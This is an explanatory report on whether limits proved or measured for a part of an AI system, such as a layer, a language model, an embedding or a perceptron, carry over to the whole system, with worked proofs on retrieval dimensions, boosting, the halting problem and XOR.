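# Do the Limits of a Component Bound the Whole AI System?

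## What is an argument from a component's limit to a system's limit?

An argument from a component's limit to a system's limit is the inference that a whole cannot do something because one of its parts cannot. The part may be one layer of a neural network, a complete language model, or the training method. The whole may be a chatbot, a program that works on a task for hours, or AI as people expect it to develop. Such arguments go back at least to the 1960s proofs about the perceptron, an early neural network, and they recur in the 2026 disputes over whether language models can lead to human-level machines. In this report, "component" means the part in which somebody found the limit, and "system" means everything that works together to produce the result being judged.

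Written out, the argument has three lines:

1. The component cannot do X.
2. The system consists of such components.
3. So the system cannot do X.

A dispute in June 2025 shows this kind of argument in use. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested whether language models could write out solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, discussed the result in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM. He also reported a remark by Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of the Apple paper, that even giving the model the solution algorithm had not helped.

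Part of the disagreement is over whether line 1 is true. According to *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did not attempt the long version. With nine or more disks, it wrote that the full listing would take too much text, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong answer without working through the moves. But the larger disagreement is over what would follow if line 1 were true. The same models can write a short program that prints all 32,767 moves in under a second. A language model with a code interpreter therefore solves a puzzle that the model alone does not, and the reply questions why anyone should judge the model by itself when products such as ChatGPT already include an interpreter.

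Line 3 does not follow from lines 1 and 2 alone. The argument also needs a linking premise, which people seldom state: whatever such components cannot do, a system made of them cannot do either. *The fallacies of composition and division*, by van Eemeren and Grootendorst, identifies the same gap in all part-to-whole reasoning. On its analysis, such reasoning rests on an unexpressed premise that what applies to the properties of the parts also applies to the whole. Adding the linking premise makes the argument valid, so the only remaining question is whether that premise is true.

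Marcus can avoid this problem. According to the Alignment Forum post, he holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, must reliably do 13-digit arithmetic and solve an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, writing out the moves by hand. On that definition, the unaided model is the whole system being judged, so he needs no premise linking a component's limit to the system's. But he needs a reason to define AGI so strictly, and the post disputes that he has one.

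### The fallacy of composition

Philosophers call the mistake of trusting a false linking premise the fallacy of composition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines it as wrongly taking a property of the parts to transfer to the whole. The inference is often correct. If every part of a chair is wooden, the chair is wooden. But it also often fails. A house can be made of bricks even though no brick is a house, and sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but combine to form table salt, which people eat.

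Van Eemeren and Grootendorst conclude that a property passes from parts to whole only if it involves no comparison and does not depend on how the parts are arranged. "Light" involves a comparison. A machine made entirely of light parts may still be heavy, because "light" means one thing for a bolt and another for a harvester. Shape depends on arrangement, since four triangles can form a bigger triangle or a rectangle. "Wooden" meets both conditions. The ability to solve a certain problem seems not to, since what a machine can do depends heavily on how its parts connect. For example, a computer program can sort a list even though none of its instructions can do so alone.

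The Fallacy Files' *Composition* has an example even closer to the AI case. A thing is visible if all its parts are visible, but it can also be visible when none of them are. Each cell of a human body is too small to see, yet the body is visible. A limit is a negative property like invisibility, since it is something a component or system cannot do.

Recognizing this form in an argument about AI shows which premise to check, the one linking the component's limit to the system's, but does not refute the argument. Some limits of a part do limit the whole, as when a chain can bear no more than its weakest link. *The Fallacy of Composition* (Finocchiaro, 2015) lists as an open problem in the field how to tell a part-to-whole argument that is merely incorrect from one that is fallacious.

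### From a layer to an agent

What the premise has to cover in AI depends on which components contain which others. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a fixed stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list, and a mechanism called attention lets it use the numbers for other tokens in doing so. The layers compute with weights, which are numbers set by training.

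A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Because the number of layers is fixed, a standard transformer does the same amount of arithmetic per pass on a hard question as on an easy one of equal length. To generate more tokens, the software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. This loop lets the model write down intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, so later passes can use the results of earlier ones.

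A scaffold, also called a harness, is ordinary software around the loop that calls the model repeatedly, selects the past text it receives, and carries out its requests to search the web or run a program. A model that takes actions over many steps through a scaffold is called an agent. Several agents may work together, with a person or a program checking their output.

The layer sits inside the forward pass, the pass inside the loop, and the loop inside the scaffold. "The system" can mean any of these except the layer, and each is a component of the next one out. The same ambiguity arises in law. Under the EU AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and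 policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system unclear in much of this material. It proposes counting the trained weights and architecture as the model and everything added to them as the rest of the system. Blame can depend on where the line is drawn. In a case the paper describes, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material because it found that the components around the model had elicited the obscene output.

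ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the choice of boundary can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% in a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved. In a second harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, its best score was 99.9%, and it reached 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Someone who had seen only the results from the first harness might have reported a limit of around 60% for the model, when that limit belonged to the model and the harness together.

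ARC Prize publishes both numbers because one measures how models compare under identical minimal conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. Readers easily confuse the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% from the second harness with an older model's 7.8% from the first.

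Training is a stage in making a model, not a part of the running machine, so it falls outside this nest. It has two main phases. In pretraining, engineers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the engineers' software shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. As *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, points out, the first GPT-3 went through only pretraining, while current models go through both phases.

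People nevertheless argue from the training method as they do from a layer. They say that because the model learned by predicting tokens, it is "just a next-token predictor" and cannot think. The page on If Anyone Builds It counters this with the example of a picture of a red flower, which a computer stores as ones and zeros, none of them red. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, calls the inference a confusion of levels. He argues that evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is still just doing a sum. Both replies show that the conclusion does not follow from the training method, though an analogy cannot settle whether models do think.

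### Four kinds of limit

"Cannot" in line 1 covers at least four different findings, and they do not carry the same weight.

- Impossibility: no setting of the weights makes the component do X. Peng and colleagues (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a result of this kind about composition, the joining of one fact to another (who someone's father was, then when the father was born), for a transformer layer.
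- Learnability: a suitable setting may exist, but training will not find it. Marcus argued in the 1990s and 2000s that plain, fully connected networks cannot learn important aspects of natural language.
- Reliability: the component does X only some of the time. Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, measured 55% and 59% accuracy for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the multiplication of three-digit numbers.
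- Cost: the component does X but uses too much time, text or money. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of counting the letter r in a string. By his rough estimate in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, a model good enough to do it unaided costs about a million times as much per example as a line of Python that a weaker model can write.

A proof stays valid, but only for the object it is about. A measured success rate describes a working product and may be useless two years later. The multiplication figures are from 2023, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

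The kind of limit can also change when the boundary moves. Peng and colleagues note that a short chain of thought can plausibly get around their impossibility result, but they prove that a long cascade of compositions would need far more chain-of-thought tokens. So a task that is impossible for the single layer may be possible for the wider system if it generates enough text. In that case, a claim about the system should state how much text the task requires and what that text costs to generate, rather than that the system cannot do it.

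### The reverse error

The same faulty premise can also make people too optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the fallacy of composition with an investigative team whose members are all excellent researchers. The team is not necessarily excellent, because its members may not work well together. In AI, the corresponding mistake is to assume that a strong model makes a strong system, or that adding another part will always help.

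GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, is one example. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders credit it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics. But it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the same conclusion. The harness was not the whole explanation, since even at 38.3% the model was below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

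### What people use the argument for

People mostly use the argument to support forecasts. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* traces about 60 years of claims that neural networks have fundamental limits and finds a common pattern. The critic accepts that the networks do impressive things, shows that they fail in a theoretical setting or on a toy problem, and concludes that the impressive things were an illusion. Quanta Magazine reported on the composition results in January 2025 under the heading "Hard Limits".

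People who start from the same failures draw conclusions that differ considerably in scope. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* reports on a February 2026 survey of transformers' reasoning failures. Co-author Peiyang Song of Caltech expects that scaling alone will probably not cure all of them and that human-level reasoning may require new architectures, but he counts language models as clearly part of the path to AGI. In the same article, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute goes further, saying that we have "basically found the limits of transformers". Nanni's claim depends much more on the premise linking the component's limits to the system's, because it covers anything that might be built on transformers, whereas Song's concerns only one way of improving them.

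Researchers also use the argument to say what their field should work on next. Dziri and colleagues conclude that fundamental innovations are required "to address or complement these limitations", and "complement" could include a remedy outside the transformer. Firms want to know where a language model will be worth the money and effort they put into it. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in a strategy journal, argues from the way language models work that they cannot produce strategic or scientific breakthroughs. If OpenAI's account of the cycle double cover conjecture is right, that claim is already in some doubt, at least for mathematics. Brooker, who builds systems for a living, is more interested in what a model can do together with databases, browsers and logic solvers, and he doesn't mind if the model on its own remains bad at the Tower of Hanoi.

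## When does a limit on a part carry over to the whole?

The linking premise is provably true for some arrangements of the parts and provably false for others.

### Closure

A set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. The even numbers are closed under addition, so a sum of even numbers is never odd, however many there are. If all the components of a system belong to a set, and the system combines them only by operations under which that set is closed, then the system also belongs to the set and has every limit that all members of the set share.

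Linear layers are the textbook case in neural networks of a limit that carries over from the part to the whole. A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a grid of weights W. Feeding one layer's output into another gives W2(W1x) = (W2W1)x, and W2W1 is itself a grid of weights. A single linear layer can therefore compute anything that a stack of a hundred can. For example, no stack of linear layers can compute the absolute value, which turns both 3 and −3 into 3. With one input and one output, the graph of any such stack is a straight line, while the graph of the absolute value has a corner at zero.

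Putting one nonlinear step between two linear layers can remove a limit that both layers have. For example, no linear layer can compute the absolute value, but two can with a rectifier (ReLU) between them. The rectifier is a common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x). The rectifier turns the pair for 3 into (3, 0) and the pair for −3 into (0, 3), and the last layer adds the two entries, which gives 3 both times. The rectifier can't compute the absolute value by itself either, since it turns −3 into 0.

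A similar question comes up when a system consists of many copies of one language model. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, asked when combining the copies' outputs yields something that no single copy would produce under any prompt. They represent an output as a list of amounts, one for each characteristic it might have, and a model's limits as constraints on those amounts. They prove that combining adds nothing unless it does at least one of these things:

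- it produces an output that violates the constraints on a single copy;
- it produces an output with more characteristics than the outputs that went into it;
- it takes outputs that sit right at a constraint and produces one that has some slack.

Suppose a model asked for a reading list always includes at least one made-up reference for every real one. One copy returns a real paper R and an invented paper A, and another returns R and an invented paper B. Joining such lists end to end preserves the limit, because each list contains at least as many invented papers as real ones. But keeping only the references that appear on both lists leaves just R, which no single copy could have returned. This works only if the copies invent different papers. Whether a limit carries over to the whole therefore depends on both the components and how they are combined. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan built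 working examples of all three mechanisms in a toy reference-listing task with GPT-5.4 and two smaller OpenAI models.

### Bottlenecks

The linking premise also holds when everything the system learns about a question has to pass through the limited component. In information theory, the exact form of this claim is the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If a machine computes Z from Y with no other access to X, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), however powerful the machine is.

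For example, the suit of a card drawn at random has two bits of uncertainty, and a scanner that reports only whether the card is red or black provides one bit. A computer that relies on this scanner alone can't identify the suit more than half the time. The limit no longer applies if the computer has another source of information about the card. A second scanner that only separates hearts and spades from diamonds and clubs couldn't identify the suit alone either, but the two reports together always identify it.

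*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a master's student, applies the same reasoning to language-model systems. If two situations look identical at the system's interface, every computation behind the interface treats them identically. If they are also equally common and require opposite answers, accuracy on them cannot exceed one half. More reasoning or search won't help, but a tool or document that distinguishes the two situations will. The theorem is elementary, but it is useful for sorting proposed fixes, even those sold under the same name. For example, a retrieval tool that filters evidence the model already has leaves the limit in place, while one that fetches a missing fact can remove it.

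### The embedding limit on search

The best-known recent bottleneck argument in AI is about search. Many search systems use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a single vector, a list of d numbers. The system computes a vector for every document in advance. When a query arrives, the system computes the query's vector, scores each document by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. A document's d numbers are the only information about it that affects the ranking.

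Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how large d must be if, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query is to return exactly that set. They require a margin γ, so that each wanted document outscores each unwanted one by at least 2γ. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Two different sets of k documents each contain a document that the other lacks. The query for one set must rank these two documents in one order, and the query for the other set must rank them in the opposite order, each time by at least 2γ.
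2. It follows that the two query vectors lie at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such balls fit.

The number of possible sets of k documents from n, C(n,k), can't exceed (1 + 1/γ)^d, so the number of dimensions, d, must be at least log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ). With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, that is at least 12 dimensions for pairs (k = 2), 425 for sets of a hundred and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. According to Weller and colleagues, most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

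They also built a test called LIMIT. Each document lists what one person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing, such as quokkas. Each query has exactly two correct documents. The 1,000 queries cover nearly every possible pair from a set of 46 documents, and the full version adds almost 50,000 documents that are never correct. The table gives recall, the share of correct documents that appear among the first 2 or the first 100 results.

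| System | What it stores per document | Recall in first 2, 46 documents | Recall in first 100, 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | one vector, 4,096 numbers | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding | one vector, 3,072 numbers | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever | one vector, 4,096 numbers | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | weights for the words it contains | 97.8% | 93.6% |

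BM25 is a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s. The single-vector models do very badly on a simple task, but the theorem may not explain why.

A limit on a part usually doesn't carry over to the whole. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that vectors of 2k + 1 numbers can rank the right k documents first for any fixed collection of queries, so five numbers are enough for LIMIT. Weller and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that without a margin the required dimension depends only on k, but add that the construction needs unlimited numerical precision, which no computer has. Even with a margin, the limit on dimension doesn't fully explain the models' failures. When Weller and colleagues skipped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents,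 and they concede that the real models must have other weaknesses too.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured how much of the failure comes from the geometry. They froze the document vectors and searched, for each query, for the query vector that would retrieve the most correct documents. They tested 20 datasets, including LIMIT, and found query vectors with recall above 95% on nearly all of them, even when the document vectors came from a small, old model. The main exception was a dataset in which the median query has 529 correct documents. Trained models, which have to produce the query vector from the query's text, rarely got above 50% and were often below 25%. After extra training on BRIGHT, a benchmark of hard questions, the larger of two models reached 98% on the training queries and about 25% on new ones.

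On these benchmarks, then, learnability limits performance well before the proved limit on dimension does. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial search task in which a small network would retrieve perfectly, but any learner that sees its training data only through averages needs exponentially many averages to do better than chance. They offer this as evidence that learning can be the obstacle, but don't claim that real search tasks have the same structure.

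Researchers disagree about how much training can help on LIMIT itself. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar examples about other likes, which raised recall in the first ten results to only 2.8%, and concluded that unfamiliar data was not the problem. S and colleagues split LIMIT's own queries at random and trained on one part. Recall in the first ten results on the other part rose from about 1% to about 40%, but the model's recall on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, fell by more than 40%. Wikum and colleagues also split the queries and got only 6.8% on new queries, using the stricter measure of recall in the first two results. Because the experiments used different models, data and measures, they don't settle how much training can help.

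#### Ways around the vector

Several designs avoid the single vector:

- Keyword search gives every word in the vocabulary its own dimension. It fails when the words don't match: after Weller and colleagues replaced the listed items with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below most of the embedding models.
- Multi-vector models keep one vector per token. For each query token they find the best-matching document token, and they add up these best scores. *NeoMME* (2026) notes the cost, which is that storage grows with the length of the text and scoring takes more computation.
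- A reranker reads the query and the documents together. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly.

Whether a reranker lifts the limit on a whole search engine depends on its place in the pipeline. Reading 50,000 documents for each query is too slow, so engineers usually have an embedding model pick perhaps 100 candidates and the reranker sort them. On the full LIMIT test, a perfect reranker behind Promptriever would find at most 18.9% of the correct documents, because it receives only the candidates Promptriever picks. In that pipeline the embedding model is a bottleneck and the linking premise holds. If the engineers add keyword search as a second source of candidates, the premise fails, and the ceiling on this test rises to at least 93.6%.

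### Universal laws

Some limits apply directly to the whole system, whatever its parts are. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a decider, H, existed, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program and runs H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it won't. So H is wrong about D, and the same construction produces a counterexample for any other proposed decider.

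A language model connected to a database, a proof checker and a thousand copies of itself is still a program. The theorem therefore applies directly to the whole system, without a further premise that the limits of a part carry over to the whole. Because it applies to programs in general, including transformers, whatever might replace them, and ordinary accounting software, it gives no reason to prefer one AI design to another.

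### Two ways to assemble a limit away

A finite-state controller is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once, from left to right, and updates its state at each letter. No such controller can recognize palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions) of every length. For example, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ten-letter strings of a's and b's, so a controller with 1,000 states must end in the same state after reading two different ones, u and v. If it then reads the reversal of u, it must give the same answer in both cases, but u followed by its reversal is a palindrome and v followed by the reversal of u is not. The controller therefore gives the wrong answer for at least one 20-letter string. This is a bottleneck again, because the machine stores everything it keeps about the first half in its current state.

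If the controller also has a tape that it can move along, read and write on, it needs fewer than ten states to check strings of any length. It records the first letter, erases it, moves to the far end, checks that the last letter matches, erases that one too, and moves back to start again. A finite controller with an unlimited tape is a Turing machine, which can carry out any computation that any known computer can. The tape can't recognize anything without the controller, and the proof about the controller alone is still correct. This method takes more time, because the controller makes about n²/2 moves for n letters, or half a million for a string of 1,000.

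Boosting does something similar for accuracy. A weak learner is a training method whose rules are only slightly better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. In 1990 Robert Schapire proved that one can always turn such a learner into an accurate one, provided it meets a condition described below. AdaBoost, the standard method, which he later developed with Yoav Freund, works like this:

1. Give every training example the same weight and have the weak learner find a rule.
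2. Raise the weights of the examples that the rule got wrong and lower the others, until the wrong ones make up exactly half the total.
3. Have the learner find a new rule for the reweighted examples, and repeat for T rounds.
4. To answer a question, let all the rules vote, with more say for the more accurate ones.

If every rule is right on at least a share ½ + γ of the weight in its round, the final vote's error on the training examples is at most exp(−2γ²T). With γ = 0.1, each rule is right 60% of the time. After 50 rounds the guarantee is an error of at most 37%, hardly better than the 40% of a single rule. After 500 rounds it is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. On a training set of 20,000 examples that is less than one mistake, so there are none. (The formula covers only the training examples, and accuracy on new ones takes a further argument.)

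The edge γ must hold on every reweighting of the data that the method produces. After step 2, the old rule is right on exactly half the weight, so repeating it doesn't help and the learner has to find a new rule. Combining five hundred copies of one rule that is 60% accurate still gives 60% accuracy. The condition can be impossible to meet. If two training examples look identical but have different labels, every rule scores 50% when each example carries half the weight, just as in Liu's theorem.

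Boosting requires a learner to do slightly better than chance on every possible reweighting of the training examples, which is a much stronger condition than it sounds. By the minimax theorem from game theory, a learner can meet it only if some weighted vote of its rules already gets every training example right. So anyone who cites boosting to show that many mediocre AI models will add up to an excellent one needs evidence that the models still beat chance on the hard cases. An average score of 60% doesn't show that. Plain voting among repeated answers is a different procedure with its own requirements.

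### Checking the wording

An argument that a limit carries over must also keep the task, the input size and the standard of success the same in its premise and its conclusion. Arguments often change one of these. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) proved that single vectors may need to be enormous to reproduce the numerical scores of a multi-vector model. But a search engine only has to put the right documents first. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in the case used in that proof, single vectors of modest size put the documents in the right order. It then gave a separate proof that, for a different family of cases, getting the order right requires exponentially large single vectors, which does establish a limit for search.

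The size of the input can change a result even when the question stays the same. With the same queries and correct answers, Promptriever finds 54.3% of the right people in its first two results when LIMIT has 46 documents, but only 3.0% when it has 50,000. This happens because a larger collection has more irrelevant documents that score highly by chance.

A limit can depend on the numerical threshold used to define success. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that when every set of k documents must be retrievable, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k), regardless of the number of dimensions. For k = 100, that is 0.05. The calculation by Weller and colleagues that gave 425 dimensions for sets of 100 assumed a margin of 0.1, which no embedding can achieve for sets of that size, however many dimensions it has. The alarming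 results for large k therefore come at least partly from the margin the calculation assumed.

Systems may also never get near the limit in practice. Bangachev and colleagues asked why vectors of about 1,000 numbers work as well as they do on collections of millions or billions of documents. They prove that the dimension needed for the best possible margin grows only in proportion to k log(n/k). For a fixed small k, a thousandfold increase in the number of documents, n, adds a constant amount to the required dimension instead of multiplying it.

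The multi-vector proof by Agarwal and colleagues is a more extreme case. It covers searches that combine m conditions, each of which a document can satisfy in several ways, such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". Single vectors need a dimension exponential in m, while the multi-vector representation has a size proportional to m^6. But the constants are so large that, with just two conditions, the construction gives each document about 772 million vectors of 772 million numbers each. This is impractical, so the theorem alone is no reason to choose a multi-vector search engine. The paper's shopping benchmark, which has 50,000 products and queries of this and/or form, provides better evidence. Multi-vector models scored about twice as well on it as single-vector ones, even after both had extra training on the task.

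The halting problem has the same gap between theorem and practice. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software-verification competition and asked whether each one always stops. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third among the competition's specialized tools. To get those scores, the researchers sampled ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" unless all ten agreed. The competition doesn't penalize "unknown", but it deducts 32 points for wrongly declaring that a program stops. Turing's theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, but it allows one that is right about most of the programs people write and abstains on the rest.

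The same models did much worse when they also had to prove their answers. GPT-5 supplied a proof that the checking software accepted in only 41% of the cases where it correctly answered that a program could run forever. That shortfall has little to do with undecidability, since the competition's checkers can usually confirm a valid proof in under a second.

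## What did the perceptron proofs of 1969 show about neural networks?

The perceptron is a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and b. Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that no choice of weights and b works for some simple tasks. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end.

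### The XOR problem

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a perceptron with weights w1 and w2 computed it. Each of the four possible inputs then imposes a condition:

- 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- 1 and 0 must give 1, so w1 + b > 0
- 0 and 1 must give 1, so w2 + b > 0
- 1 and 1 must give 0, so w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both, so no amount of training or data will help.

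Adding one unit removes the limit. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described a network with a single hidden unit, one between the inputs and the output, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. The hidden unit outputs 1 when x1 + x2 is above 1.5. The output unit reads both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and it outputs 1 when its total is above 0.5.

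| x1, x2 | h | x1 + x2 − 2h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both units are perceptrons. Neither could compute XOR from x1 and x2 alone, but together they can when one feeds its output into the other. Connected perceptrons can therefore compute functions that a single perceptron cannot.

### Parity and connectedness

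XOR is a minor case in the book. The machines that Minsky and Papert studied take an image made of black and white points as input, compute yes-or-no features of it, and then take a weighted vote among those features. The designer fixes the features, and training sets only the weights and the threshold. Without some restriction on the features, there would be no limits to prove, since one feature could be the right answer. The book mainly restricts the order, which is the largest number of points that any one feature depends on. XOR needs only order 2, because adding the feature "both inputs are 1" to the two individual inputs is enough to solve it.

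Parity is the question of whether the number of black points is odd, and XOR is parity for two points. For n points it needs order n, so at least one feature must depend on every point in the image. *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, calls this the most important result in the book. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a machine of order k computes parity. Any feature of k points is a weighted sum of simpler features, each of which asks only whether all the points in some group of at most k are black. The vote can therefore run over these group features instead.
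2. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are black, so it doesn't change the right answer. Averaging the weights over every possible shuffle gives a machine that still works, and in which all groups of the same size have the same weight.
3. An image with m black points contains C(m,j) all-black groups of size j. The total vote is therefore a polynomial in m, of degree at most k.
4. As m runs from 0 to n, the total has to fall on alternate sides of the threshold, which makes n crossings. Only a polynomial of degree n or more can cross a level n times, so k is at least n.

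Minsky and Papert first proved that a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, if each feature covers only a small region. They drew four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves two pieces again. No feature covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the vote add up. If each change alone raises the vote above the threshold, both together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. The algebra is the same as for XOR, with the two ends as the inputs.

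The result also holds when each feature can use points from anywhere in the image, but only a limited number of them. On a grid of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap around, some features would have to depend on many hundreds of points. Rosenblatt had proved that a perceptron with enough features can in principle compute anything, so the limit is on what it can compute with given resources. Minsky and Papert argued that some tasks would need more features than could physically be built.

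Other tasks turned out to be easier than they look. A figure is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, unless a white point lies on the line between two black ones. Checking every set of three points is enough, so convexity needs only order 3. Papert (1988) said in *One AI or Many?* that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons can do.

The book was also a reply to enthusiasts who had treated a convergence theorem from Rosenblatt's group as a promise about what the whole machine could learn. The theorem guarantees only that the learning rule will find suitable weights if any exist. Minsky and Papert pointed out that trying every possible setting would find them too, so the guarantee means little without a bound on the time. They gave cases in which the time grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. In other cases, the ratio between the largest and smallest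 weights grows so quickly that, beyond about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store them.

### The conjecture about more layers

A network with a hidden layer can compute parity, and none of these proofs shows otherwise. A simple design uses n hidden units, each of which reads all n points. The first fires if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit gives them alternating weights of +1 and −1, starting with +1. With three black points the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. The parity theorem still holds for this network, because its hidden units depend on every point.

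Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers add power. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of simple threshold units can compute every logical function, and *Perceptrons* mentions that such units could form a universal computer. Rumelhart and colleagues also credit the book with pointing out that enough hidden units can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. But nobody had a training rule for hidden units as good as the one for a single layer.

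Minsky and Papert then went beyond their theorems. They saw no reason to expect that any of the single-layer perceptron's attractive properties, including its learning theorem, would carry over to many layers. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, they wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They also called testing that judgment an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover "some powerful convergence theorem".

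O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this guess the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, since Minsky and Papert labeled it as a guess, but they were less careful elsewhere. In a 1971 report aimed at funding agencies, they discussed machines in which a layer of perceptrons feeds another perceptron. They admitted that almost nothing was known about what such machines can compute, but said they believed one "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". They were wrong at least about parity, which requires a perceptron of the highest possible order but can be computed by the design above.

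### Did the book stop the research?

Historians and participants disagree about how much *Perceptrons* contributed to the decline in neural network research after 1969. In the popular account, the book ended that research for more than a decade.

The field was in trouble before the book came out. Minsky and Papert estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, with generally disappointing results. The machines worked well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems got harder, and making them bigger usually didn't help much. In the 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert blamed the decline on the lack of a better learning method. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and an early decline would not entirely clear them of responsibility, because they had already published similar results in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967).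 Papert also admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he wanted to stop money and effort going into practical applications he thought misguided.

Researchers at the time objected that the book's target was too narrow. H. D. Block complained in a 1970 review that it covered "a severely limited class of machines". *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), a set of machine learning seminar notes, likewise says that practitioners meant something richer by "perceptron" than the book did.

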